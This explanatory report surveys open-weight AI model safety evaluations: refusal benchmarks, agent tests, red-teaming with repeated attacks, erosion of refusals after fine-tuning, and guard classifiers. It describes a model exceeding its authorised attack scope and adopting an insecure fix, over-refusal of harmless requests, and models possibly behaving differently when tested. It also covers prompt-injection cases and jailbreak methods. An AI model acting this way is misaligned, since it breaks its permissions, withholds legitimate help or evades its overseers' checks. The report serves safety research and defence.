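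Beam's first place deserves some caution because Reflection AI built the test and ranked its own model on it. The company also used the test to guide Beam's safety training, which rewarded the model using a similar judge and scoring rule. The other developers could not use the test this way. The test also follows Reflection AI's safety policy, which may forbid some things other companies allow. This may partly explain why Muse Glimmer declined 71.4% of requests classed as harmful adult sexual content, compared with 96.0% for Beam.

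Reflection AI also emphasises that Beam is on the "Pareto frontier", meaning that no other tested model did better on both harmful and harmless requests. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because the model that declines the most harmful requests is always on that frontier, even if it also declines every harmless one. The 81.5% rate on harmless requests is more informative and leaves plenty of room for improvement.

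A second test partly confirms the ranking. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote 398 high-risk biology requests that a model should refuse and 144 benign ones that it should answer. Reflection AI ran the test on the same 13 models. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the high-risk requests, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. None of the other ten refused more than 35.9%. The top three also led on biological weapons in Reflection AI's own test, in the same order.

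The rates themselves were much lower, and Beam's fell by almost 19 points. The two tests use different prompts and scoring rules, so neither gives Beam's true refusal rate. Three of the tested models, including gpt-oss-120b, served as the jury that decided which answers were refusals, which is another reason to distrust small gaps. Still, Beam had the highest score of the 13 models on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous pathogens. If it addresses about a third of high-risk requests, its refusals only partly keep that knowledge from someone running it without a guard.

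The SecureBio test also produced few false refusals. Beam answered 97.2% of the benign biology questions, and the other models answered between 97.7% and 100%. In Reflection AI's own test, Beam answered only 87.7% of clearly harmless requests, and 81.5% of clearly harmless and permissible grey-area requests combined.

To estimate what ordinary users would see, the company gave the models 100,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Beam refused 2.3% and redirected 1.1%. Refusal rates across the models ranged from 1.7% to 4.3%. Some of these refusals were probably correct, because the collection may still include harmful requests. The false refusals will mostly affect people with legitimate questions about sensitive subjects.

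Reflection AI also tested Beam in compressed form and with a search tool. Many people download compressed models, which store parameters less precisely to save memory. Two compressed versions of Beam declined or redirected 88.5% and 89.7% of harmful requests, so compression did not measurably lower the rate. Giving Beam a search tool lowered it slightly. The company says that instructions in the system or developer message to ignore safety training may have a larger effect. This matters more for downloaded copies, because their users write their own system prompts.

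Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Beam's reasoning and answers included remarks about being tested roughly as often on most of the safety prompts as on ordinary ones. These remarks were more common on adversarial prompts, where the output sometimes described the user as trying to trick the model. This check is only partly reassuring, because a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

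### Harmful actions with tools

An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools, such as sending email or running code. An agent that complies with a harmful request can act on it, and the action may do damage before anyone reads the output.

Reflection AI tested this in two ways. In the first, each model continued a prepared record of a task that had reached the point of an unsafe action. Beam and seven of the 12 other models had a compliance rate of 0%, and the highest rate was 7.3%, for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

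In the second test, another language model played a malicious user and also simulated the results of the tools. It began with a legitimate task, then worked towards a harmful goal over at most 15 turns, changing its approach when the tested model refused. Each category of harm had 10 scenarios, and each model went through every scenario 10 times. A separate judge graded the whole exchange. A model could fail by taking one practical step towards the goal, even if it refused later.

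Harmful compliance in these longer tasks ranged from 4.4% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 52.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Results from the first test barely predicted these rates. For example, the rate for gpt-oss-120b was 0.9% at a single prepared decision and 47.0% under sustained pressure.

Refusals in chat were also a poor guide to safety with tools. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the safest model with tools but ranked tenth of 13 in chat, while gpt-oss-120b ranked third in chat and next to last with tools. The long tasks covered only 11 of the 15 categories, but the mismatch remains when the chat scores are limited to those 11. The rank correlation between chat safety and safety with tools is then about −0.15, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. With only 13 models, this can't be distinguished from no relationship.

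The test left out biological, chemical, and radiological or nuclear weapons, and offensive cyber operations. Reflection AI says these are hard to simulate realistically and that it covered them in other evaluations. But they include the most dangerous uses of an agent, and the other evaluations mostly measured capability. Beam's 14.5% therefore can't be used to estimate how often it would help with a cyberattack when given tools.

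The long tasks also had no harmless counterparts, and the published results include no false-refusal rate for agents, so a model could score well by tending not to act. The report's results on indirect prompt injection show why this matters. In these tests, Reflection AI hid instructions in material that an agent reads while working for an honest user, such as an email telling it to forward private data. Nemotron 3 Ultra carried out the hidden instructions in only 4.6% of cases on one of the two test sets, but it also completed only 21.7% of the ordinary tasks on that set when there was no attack.

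In the same test, Beam carried out the hidden instructions in 3.1% and 3.6% of cases on the two sets. The rates were 32.5% and 38.6% for gpt-oss-120b, and 43.4% and 45.4% for Inkling 1T. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never carried them out. All the models ran without a defensive system prompt and faced one fixed attack, so an attacker who adapted to a particular model would probably do better.

Agents can also cause harm without a malicious user or a hidden instruction. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, gave Beam tasks that it could complete either honestly or by breaking a stated rule. Beam adopted an insecure fix from an internal forum in 6 of 44 attempts. When it could finish a security exercise only by going beyond the systems it had permission to attack, it did so in four of five attempts, but it never did when an authorised solution existed. These samples are very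 small. Safety fine-tuning aimed at harmful requests may do little in such cases, because the user hasn't made a harmful request.

### Repeated attempts

Most of these tests run each prompt a few times, but a determined user can keep trying. Reflection AI commissioned Gray Swan to attack Beam using models trained to find weaknesses, which made up to 200 attempts per scenario. The scenarios covered biological weapons (50), chemical weapons (50), cyber offence (100), other harmful content and persuasion (50), and prompt injection (85).

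For biological and chemical weapons, an attempt counted as a success only if the answer earned more than 70% of the points on a list of specific practical details. This is much stricter than the conversation test, where any attempt to answer counted as harmful compliance.

The attack success rate, the share of individual attempts that succeeded, was low in every area. The break rate, the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, was much higher. It was below 50% for biological and chemical scenarios, but above 50% for cyber offence, influence operations, general harmful content and prompt injection.

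These two results are easy to reconcile. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p = 0.005$ and $n = 200$, the chance of at least one harmful answer is $1 - 0.995^{200} \approx 0.63$, so a model that resists 99.5% of attempts would give a harmful answer at least once in about 63% of scenarios. To keep that share below half, it would have to resist more than about 99.65% of attempts.

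Independence is only an approximation, partly because some scenarios are harder to break than others. If half of them never break and the other half have a 1% chance per attempt, the average chance is still 0.5%, but the expected break rate falls to about 43%. If all the successes come from one scenario in 20, where each attempt has a 10% chance, the break rate falls to about 5%. For a given average, uneven difficulty always lowers the break rate, so nobody can reliably calculate one from the other.

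The attempts also affect each other. An attacker can learn from a refusal and choose an approach more likely to succeed. Several attempts may belong to the same conversation, where an early refusal or concession influences what follows.

The rate that matters depends on who is running the model. A hosted service can notice a user who makes 200 suspicious requests and suspend the account. Someone with a downloaded copy can make as many attempts as their computer allows, and nobody else will know. Against that person, the break rate is the better measure of protection. But it overstates what a novice could do, because Gray Swan's software had a judge to identify successful answers. A person without training might not recognise the one useful answer among 199 refusals and mistakes, especially in biology.

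Gray Swan is independent of Reflection AI, but Reflection AI paid for the work and published the results. The other 12 models did not face an equivalent attack, so the results can't show whether Beam is harder to break. The prompt-injection part would be a poor basis for that comparison anyway, because Gray Swan had trained the attacker against Anthropic's Claude models.

### Languages other than English

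XSTest and the WildChat sample are entirely in English, so their results may not apply to other languages. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) cites evidence that the difference can be large. In a 2023 experiment, harmful prompts in languages with little training data got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time. In another study, four widely used models tested in 10 languages all gave significantly more unsafe answers outside English.

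A likely reason is that developers write most of their safety examples in English. A model may learn enough Albanian from its corpus to answer a question, but see very few refusals in Albanian. A habit of refusing in response to certain words, like the one XSTest found in Llama 2, may also transfer poorly, since the trigger words are different.

Those studies used older models, and better multilingual training may have narrowed the gap. To help test this, Zaghouani and colleagues assembled 2,951 prompts written directly in Albanian, a language with about 7.5 million speakers. The prompts cover 11 categories, including self-harm, violence and radicalisation, and average fewer than nine tokens, like the short questions people type. Prompts translated from English can miss local slang and kinds of harm. Writing the prompts in Albanian avoids part of this problem, but they use the formal standard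 language and leave out most dialect and slang.

The paper introduces the prompts but doesn't test any models on them, so it can't show whether Beam, or any other model in the 2026 comparison, would decline as many harmful requests in Albanian as in English.

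## Safety after ordinary fine-tuning by users

Behaviour tests measure a model as its developer released it. Many people train the model further before using it, and their copy may refuse less often than the one the developer tested.

### Why people train a model again

A hospital may want a model that summarises notes in its own format, and a software company may want one that writes queries for its database. Instructions in the prompt can do some of this, but the model has to process them again with every request. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) note in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning avoids this repeated processing and often gives better, more stable results. Meta's guide to Llama 2 suggested fine-tuning for custom products. The practice is now very common, and *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counts about 2,700 published derivatives of four small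 open-weight models.

Ordinary fine-tuning makes the answers in the training data more likely. The training objective has no term for preserving the model's refusals, and a dataset of database queries, for example, is unlikely to contain any refusals.

### Llama 2 before and after harmless training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, the smallest Llama 2 chat model, on three widely used harmless data sets. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions with answers. LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about images, so the researchers attached an image encoder to the model. They trained on each set for one pass, using the officially recommended settings.

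They then gave the model 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

| Training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

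After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the model responded unsafely to 53 of the 330 instructions, up from one. It still handled most of them safely, and its average score rose only from 1.05 to 1.79. Fine-tuning on the same data raised the rate of unsafe responses from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service, so the problem isn't specific to open weights.

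Fine-tuning weakened safety more in some categories than others, with fraud, malware, economic harm and political campaigning consistently among the weakest. A company that trains a model on harmless customer-service conversations might therefore also make it more willing to write a scam email. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more, but extra passes through the data did not always weaken it further.

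### Newer models

In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on three newer models. They fine-tuned each model for three passes through the data using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and needs fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. The table shows how often each model responded to HarmBench requests with answers that Llama Guard 3 classified as harmful.

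| Model | Before | After 1,000 random Alpaca examples | After 10,000 Alpaca examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.5% | 18.5% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 14.0% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.5% | 9.0% | 51.5% |

After 10,000 examples, the rate for Qwen2.5 was more than twice that for Llama 3, although both had trained on the same data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models differ greatly in how much safety they lose. But after 1,000 examples Llama 3 had the higher rate, so someone who fine-tuned on a small sample first would have judged the wrong model to be safer.

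The choice of harmless data also made a large difference. Training Llama 3.1 on Dolly instead of Alpaca raised its rate to 80%. These figures are much higher than those for Llama 2, but the prompts, judge and training method all differed, so they aren't evidence that newer models are more fragile.

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) compared more subjects in *SafeTune*. They work at Lexsi Labs, a company that publishes software for measuring and repairing this kind of damage. They trained four models for one pass over harmless data and averaged each model's refusal rate on harmful prompts across seven benchmarks. The last three columns show the change in this average in percentage points.

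| Model | Refusal rate before | Mathematics | Code | Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 |

Medical and legal data, which were tested only on the two Llama models, lowered refusals by 16 to 36 points. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. But the gap between Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 on code is too large to dismiss, so a user can't predict how far refusals will fall from the subject of the data alone.

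Fine-tuning on mathematics reduced safety the least. However, *Safety Pretraining* reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter model complied with 38.8% of harmful requests after the same kind of training, so small research models may lose their refusals more easily than commercial ones.

### Why refusals erode

One explanation is that safety training mostly alters how an answer opens. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with their base models. They took harmful requests with harmful answers and measured, at each position $k$ in the answer, how far the two models' predictions for the next token differed:

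$$D_k = \sum_{w} p_{\text{chat}}(w \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{p_{\text{chat}}(w \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the answer so far, and $w$ runs over every possible next token. A value of zero means identical predictions. The difference was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones, so once a harmful answer had begun, the rest of it was almost as likely as before safety training.

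The same researchers also tested the Llama 2 base model, which gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When they started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, because text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one. Training can therefore make a model look safe by changing only the opening of its answers, and the usual training does little to change the rest. In RLHF, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful continuation for the reward model to penalise.

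Deliberate fine-tuning can also remove refusals. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) directly measured how this changes the opening of the model's response. In five models, the probability of starting with one of 22 standard refusals fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. This result does not rule out other changes.

A second explanation is that safety training suppresses abilities without removing them, and further training weakens the suppression. The results with harmless data sets are good evidence for this. Alpaca does not teach malware writing, so a model that writes malware after training on Alpaca almost certainly had the ability already. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes a related idea called elasticity, in which a model quickly reverts towards its pretrained behaviour because pretraining used so much more data than safety training.

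Zhang and colleagues looked for the suppression in Llama 3's internal activity. They used the average difference in activity between harmful and harmless prompts as a direction for recognising harm, and the average difference between refusals and compliant answers as a direction for compliance. After harmless fine-tuning, activity on harmful requests shifted a long way towards compliance but hardly moved along the recognition direction. Harmful and harmless prompts also remained easy to tell apart. Apparently the model still recognised harmful requests but had become more likely to answer them. However, the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, so the recognition direction may partly reflect differences in style.

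The two explanations are compatible, since a thin change to the opening of an answer could suppress the abilities. But the opening may not account for the whole effect. Zhang and colleagues compared their method of finding risky training examples, which uses whole answers, with one that uses only the first ten tokens. On Alpaca with Llama 3.1, the 1,000 examples that the ten-token method rated riskiest led to a HarmBench rate of 16.5%, barely above the 14.0% for random examples, while those chosen from whole answers led to 32.0%. The gap was proportionally much smaller on Dolly, at 73.5% for the ten-token method and 85.0% for whole answers. The methods also differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence that later parts of an answer matter.

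In *Deep Ignorance*, training on harmless data did not restore the biology knowledge that had been filtered out of the original training data, because the models had never learned it and so had no suppressed knowledge to recover.

### Choosing the training data

The first defence is to screen the data. DataShield gives each training example a score for how far it pulls the model towards compliance:

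$$s = \big(h(y') - h(y)\big) \cdot v$$

In this formula, $y'$ is the answer in the training data, $y$ is the answer the original model would give, $h$ is the average internal activity over an answer, and $v$ is the compliance direction. The researchers estimate $h(y)$ from the model's activity at the end of the prompt to save computation.

When the highest-scoring fifth of 10,000 Alpaca examples was removed before training, the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench after training was 12.5% instead of 51.5% for Qwen2.5, 14.5% instead of 47.5% for Llama 3.1, and 5.5% instead of 21.5% for Llama 3. All three models were still somewhat less safe than before fine-tuning. Screening helped less on Dolly, where Llama 3.1 still gave harmful answers to 37.5% of requests.

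An ordinary content filter is a poor substitute for DataShield, because the risky examples contain nothing harmful and tend to be long answers to open-ended questions. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that Llama Guard rated most likely to be unsafe, the HarmBench rate was 25.0%, compared with 18.5% for random examples and 51.5% for those DataShield rated riskiest. Long, open-ended answers may also be what a user most wants the model to learn, and the published screening results don't cover task performance or false refusals.

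A simpler precaution is to mix safety examples, meaning harmful requests paired with refusals, into the training data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues tried this when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset. Adding 250 safety examples lowered the harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, compared with 5.5% before fine-tuning. Adding more made little difference, with rates of 19.7% for 500 examples and 22.1% for 1,000. The researchers did not report the same test for Llama 2, so the experiment doesn't show how well mixing works when an open-weight model is fine-tuned on harmless data.

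### Holding the opening in place

If refusals depend on the first few tokens, protecting those tokens during fine-tuning should preserve them. Qi, Panda and colleagues tested this by multiplying the usual training signal for each token by a weight

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{p_{\text{original}}(y_t)}{p_{\text{tuned}}(y_t)}\right)$$

where both probabilities depend on the request and the answer so far. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the tuned model comes to favour a token more than the original did. A larger $\beta_t$ makes it shrink faster. The researchers set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once the tuned model rates a token ten times as likely as the original did, the weight is about 0.02 for the second to fifth tokens and 0.89 for later ones. The model can therefore learn the body of an answer almost normally while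 its opening stays close to the original.

The table shows results for Llama-2-7b-Chat, which gave harmful answers to 1.5% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. Task scores use a different measure for mathematics than for the other two subjects.

| Training data | Harmful answers, ordinary training | Harmful answers, constrained training | Task score, ordinary training | Task score, constrained training |
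|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

This is the best evidence that the opening of a response matters in harmless fine-tuning, because the constraint applied mainly to five tokens and preserved most of the refusals. It barely reduced performance on summaries and queries, but lost about a quarter of the improvement in mathematics. Gemma 1.1 7B had almost no loss of safety to prevent, since ordinary training on the same data raised its rate of harmful responses only from 1.8% to at most 2.9%.

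*RefusalGuard* (2026), another method that limits what fine-tuning can change, kept the attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B between 4.0% and 5.5% after training on medical questions or general instructions. Methods like these help well-meaning users, but only if they choose to run them.

### Testing the tuned model again

Users who fine-tune a model can repeat the safety tests before deploying it, but a single benchmark may mislead them. Seth and colleagues' Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on medical data, refused 79.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench but 22.1% of those in AdvBench. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that a Llama model fine-tuned on mathematics looked safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another.

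The scoring method can mislead too. Some tests count an answer as a refusal only if it contains a stock phrase such as "I cannot". In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), this method and Llama Guard disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers. Llama Guard rated 8,917 of these safe even though they contained no stock phrase. Fine-tuning can change how a model words its refusals, so phrase counting may exaggerate the damage. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) uses a language model as the judge for this reason, and tests 350 harmless prompts alongside 420 harmful ones to catch false refusals.

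General benchmarks can also miss harms specific to the product. Seth and colleagues trained a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On adversarial prompts about fair lending, refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that relied on protected attributes such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. They call this a collapse, but the original model already refused very few of these prompts, so a lender would have needed the specialised test even without fine-tuning.

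If a test finds damage, some repairs are quick. Seth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 medical consultations, which lowered its HarmBench refusal rate from 87.0% to 57.5%. Blending some of its weights with those of a safety-trained reference model took 4.3 seconds and raised the rate to 72.0%, without lowering its score on medical exam questions. A different weight repair, applied at full strength, cut the refusal rate to 13.5% and the medical score from about 50% to 20.7%. After code training, one repair raised Llama 3.2's average refusal rate from 13.6% to 99.1%, above the original 78.1%. Seth and colleagues warn that this average doesn't show whether the refusals were appropriate or indiscriminate. A repaired model therefore needs testing again, on harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

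Someone who downloads a derivative that another person trained has fewer options. They can't screen its training data or constrain training that has already happened. Seth and colleagues also developed their repair advice only on models they had fine-tuned themselves. The downloader can still test the derivative and put a guard classifier in front of it.

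## How guard classifiers work and what they add in tests

A guard classifier has its own weights, so fine-tuning the chat model does not change it. Its value depends on how many of the chat model's harmful answers it stops and how many harmless requests it blocks.

### How Llama Guard labels a conversation

Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023. Inan, Upasani and colleagues built it by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on labelled conversations (*Llama Guard*, 2023). They chose the smallest Llama 2 to keep running costs low.

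For each check, software assembles a prompt from four parts:

- the task, which is to assess either the user's messages or the assistant's
- the policy, a numbered list of prohibited categories with a description of each
- the conversation
- the required format of the verdict

The model then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the violated categories. The original policy has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons (which includes biological and chemical weapons), controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. The scam email would come under criminal planning, which covers theft and other crimes that don't fit elsewhere.

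A guard classifier needs separate tasks for checking requests and answers because a harmless question can get a harmful answer. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo.

The words "safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token, so the first token of the output also provides a score:

$$s = p(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{task, policy, conversation})$$

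Software can block anything with a score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold stops more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text.

The researchers built the training data from opening requests in a set of conversations that Anthropic had collected. An internal Llama model wrote both compliant answers and refusals, and Meta's in-house testers labelled each request and each answer. This gave 13,997 labelled pairs, three quarters for training and one quarter for testing. The categories were very uneven in size, with 3,915 requests about criminal planning but only 166 about weapons and 89 about self-harm.

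The researchers also trained the guard to follow whichever policy its prompt contained. In some examples, they deleted the category that the text violated and changed the label to "safe". The operator of a novel-writing service, for instance, could delete the category for sexual content and keep the rest.

### What the first scores measured

At a given threshold, a guard's precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe, and its recall is the share of unsafe items that it flags. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall. Plotting precision against recall for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it (AUPRC) summarises how well the guard ranks unsafe items above safe ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, while random guessing scores about the share of unsafe items in the test, which was 0.48 for the requests in Meta's data.

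| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI's moderation tool | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own, requests | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's own, answers | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Perspective is an older tool for moderating online comments. The gaps on Meta's own data are large partly because only Llama Guard had been trained on Meta's policy. On OpenAI's data, OpenAI's tool did slightly better. ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, is the fairest of the three tests because none of the tools had been trained on it. Llama Guard did best there, but scored much lower than on Meta's data.

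Replacing Meta's categories in the prompt with OpenAI's raised the AUPRC on OpenAI's dataset slightly, from 0.837 to 0.847. Adding two to four examples per category raised it to 0.872, so an operator with unusual rules should supply examples as well as definitions.

### Later guards

Llama Guard 3 (2024) has 8 billion parameters. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta trained it on 13 hazard categories plus misuse of code interpreters, and added data in other languages and on tool use. Llama Guard 4, its 2025 successor, has 12 billion parameters and is built on Llama 4, according to *TRACE*.

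OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (2025), a 20-billion-parameter guard built on gpt-oss, outputs reasons for its verdicts and accepts operator-defined categories. *TRACE* marks every version of Llama Guard as lacking custom categories. This seems to conflict with Inan and colleagues' results, in which a custom policy improved Llama Guard's performance, though only slightly.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes guards with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on 1.19 million examples. To handle disagreements over policy, the guards have a third label besides "safe" and "unsafe", "controversial", for text whose acceptability depends on the setting. The Qwen team found such text by training pairs of models on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples and applying the label wherever the two disagreed. An operator can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe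 (loose mode).

The training data also included pairs of similarly worded requests, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the guard would not learn to flag a request because of a harmless verb. This addresses the kind of error that XSTest found in Llama 2.

The next table uses the F1 score, which combines precision and recall at one threshold:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

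It averages the Qwen team's results over seven English test sets for requests and seven for answers.

| Guard | Parameters | Requests | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 79.4 | 70.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 75.9 | 67.5 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 85.8 | 79.9 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 billion | 87.0 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 8 billion | 86.2 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, loose | 8 billion | 86.3 | 82.4 |

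The report gives Qwen3Guard a score of 90.0 on requests, but it chooses the better mode separately for each test set. An operator has to pick one mode in advance because real traffic arrives without labels. With either mode fixed, as in the table, Qwen3Guard scores slightly below PolyGuard-Qwen on requests but still leads on answers. Llama Guard 4 did worse than its predecessor on both requests and answers.

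*Safety Reconstructed* (2026), by other researchers, reports similar results. It introduces LLaDA-Guard, which scores text by how well a model can reconstruct it under the label "safe" compared with the label "unsafe", rather than generating a verdict word. LLaDA-Guard had the highest overall F1 at 84.91, followed by WildGuard at 84.83, NVIDIA's NemoGuard at 83.23 and Qwen3Guard at 82.75. Llama Guard 4 scored 75.80. Since the researchers were testing their own guard, its 0.08-point lead over WildGuard, a 2024 model, is no evidence of progress on this measure.

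Llama Guard does better on harmless text. On the same paper's over-refusal test, Llama Guard 3 was right 94.80% of the time and Llama Guard 4 was right 93.21% of the time, while Qwen3Guard and WildGuard did worse than LLaDA-Guard. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared ten guards and likewise concluded that the best one depends entirely on the metric. All these scores are for a guard on its own, but an operator needs to know what changes when the guard is added to a particular chat model.

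### The same chat model with and without a guard

In 2024, Meta tested the largest Llama 3 chat model, which has 405 billion parameters, with and without Llama Guard 3. The table shows the relative change in harmful answers and false refusals from adding the guard.

| Language | Harmful answers: guard on requests | Guard on answers | Both | False refusals: guard on requests | Guard on answers | Both |
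|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −76% | −75% | −86% | +95% | +25% | +102% |
| German | −57% | −60% | −77% | +32% | +14% | +37% |
| Hindi | −54% | −54% | −71% | +60% | +14% | +62% |
| French | −38% | −45% | −59% | +27% | +4% | +29% |
| Thai | −43% | −39% | −51% | +37% | +8% | +39% |

In English, checking only the answers removed almost exactly as many harmful answers as checking only the requests, and increased false refusals about a quarter as much. The "Christmas Crack" example suggests the same. An operator who can run only one check should probably check the answers.

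Checking both requests and answers removed more harmful answers but doubled the false refusals. The guard on requests left 24% of the harmful answers and the guard on answers left 25%. Together they left 14%, more than the about 6% expected if their misses had been unrelated, so the two guards tended to miss the same harmful answers.

How much a relative change matters to users depends on the starting rate. Doubling a false-refusal rate of 1% would annoy few people, but doubling a rate of 15% would make a product frustrating. The results by category are also hard to interpret without starting rates. For weapons capable of mass harm, the guard changed the English violation rate by 0%, which could mean that it missed every harmful answer or that the model gave none.

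The categories also differed in which check helped more. For hate, checking requests removed 36% of harmful answers and checking answers removed 82%. For suicide and self-harm, checking requests removed 62% and checking answers removed 31%. Each category probably contained few violations, so these gaps are less reliable than the overall figures.

Meta's cybersecurity tests found a smaller benefit. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), using Llama Guard 3 to check both requests and answers reduced compliance with requests for help with cyberattacks by 50.4% for the 405-billion-parameter model and 53.9% for the 70-billion-parameter one. On borderline but legitimate requests, the absolute false-refusal rate was 2% when the guard checked only answers and 10% when it checked both, which again favours checking only answers.

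How much a guard adds depends on the chat model. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave 100 plainly worded harmful requests to Qwen3-VL 8B, an open-weight model that accepts text and images. Without a guard, the model gave harmful answers to 3% of them. Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 of the requests but lowered that rate only to 2%, because the chat model would have refused nearly all of the blocked requests anyway.

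Pixtral 12B, another open-weight model, gave harmful answers to 60% of the same requests when they arrived as images. A guard that could read images lowered this to 2%. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard read only text, so they never received the images and the rate stayed at about 60%. A guard can therefore add a lot of protection to a model with weak refusals, if it covers every kind of input the model accepts.

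Zhang, Guan and colleagues also counted the guard's refusals separately from the chat model's, which is easy because a guard returns a fixed message when it blocks a request. WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of 100 disguised requests and the chat models refused another 34 to 44, so the guard accounted for less than half of the refusals. When the researchers gave WildGuard the requests without the disguises, it blocked 98.

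Some published evaluations give the guard that undisguised version, which an operator's guard never sees. For another defence, correcting this reduced the largest apparent benefit from 63 percentage points to 3, which was not statistically significant. The researchers found the same flaw in the design of four other released test programs. A published comparison with and without a guard can therefore greatly exaggerate the benefit if the guard had information it would lack in use.

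False refusal rates vary just as much between guards. In the same study's text tests, WildGuard blocked about 78% of harmless prompts chosen to look harmful and 13% of ordinary harmless ones, compared with about 10% and 1% for Llama Guard 3. WildGuard's higher F1 scores in other tests would matter little to an operator if it blocked that many ordinary requests.

Other recent comparisons also found a cost:

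- In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a chat model failed to answer 8% of 100 harmless prompts by itself and 26% with an 8-billion-parameter guard.
- In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), refusals of XSTest's 250 safe prompts rose from 3 to 27 when the researchers put a guard called Jev on the requests. The unguarded model was extremely permissive, answering 178 of XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts, so it left a guard plenty to catch.

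On ordinary traffic, false-refusal rates will usually be lower than on XSTest and similar sets, as Zhang, Guan and colleagues' figures illustrate.

### A hypothetical million requests

A worked example shows why small false-alarm rates matter. Its numbers are hypothetical, except that the model's failure rate is the 11.1% implied by Beam's results in Reflection AI's conversation test. Suppose a service receives $N$ requests, a share $h$ of which are harmful, and the chat model answers a share $a$ of those. The guard stops a share $c$ of the model's harmful answers and blocks a share $f$ of harmless requests. Then

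$$\text{harmful answers left} = N h a (1 - c), \qquad \text{harmless requests blocked} = N (1 - h) f$$

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1% of 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful answers without a guard | 11.1% of 10,000 | 1,110 |
| Harmful answers left with a guard that catches 80% | 20% of 1,110 | 222 |
| Harmless requests blocked at a 2% false-alarm rate | 2% of 990,000 | 19,800 |

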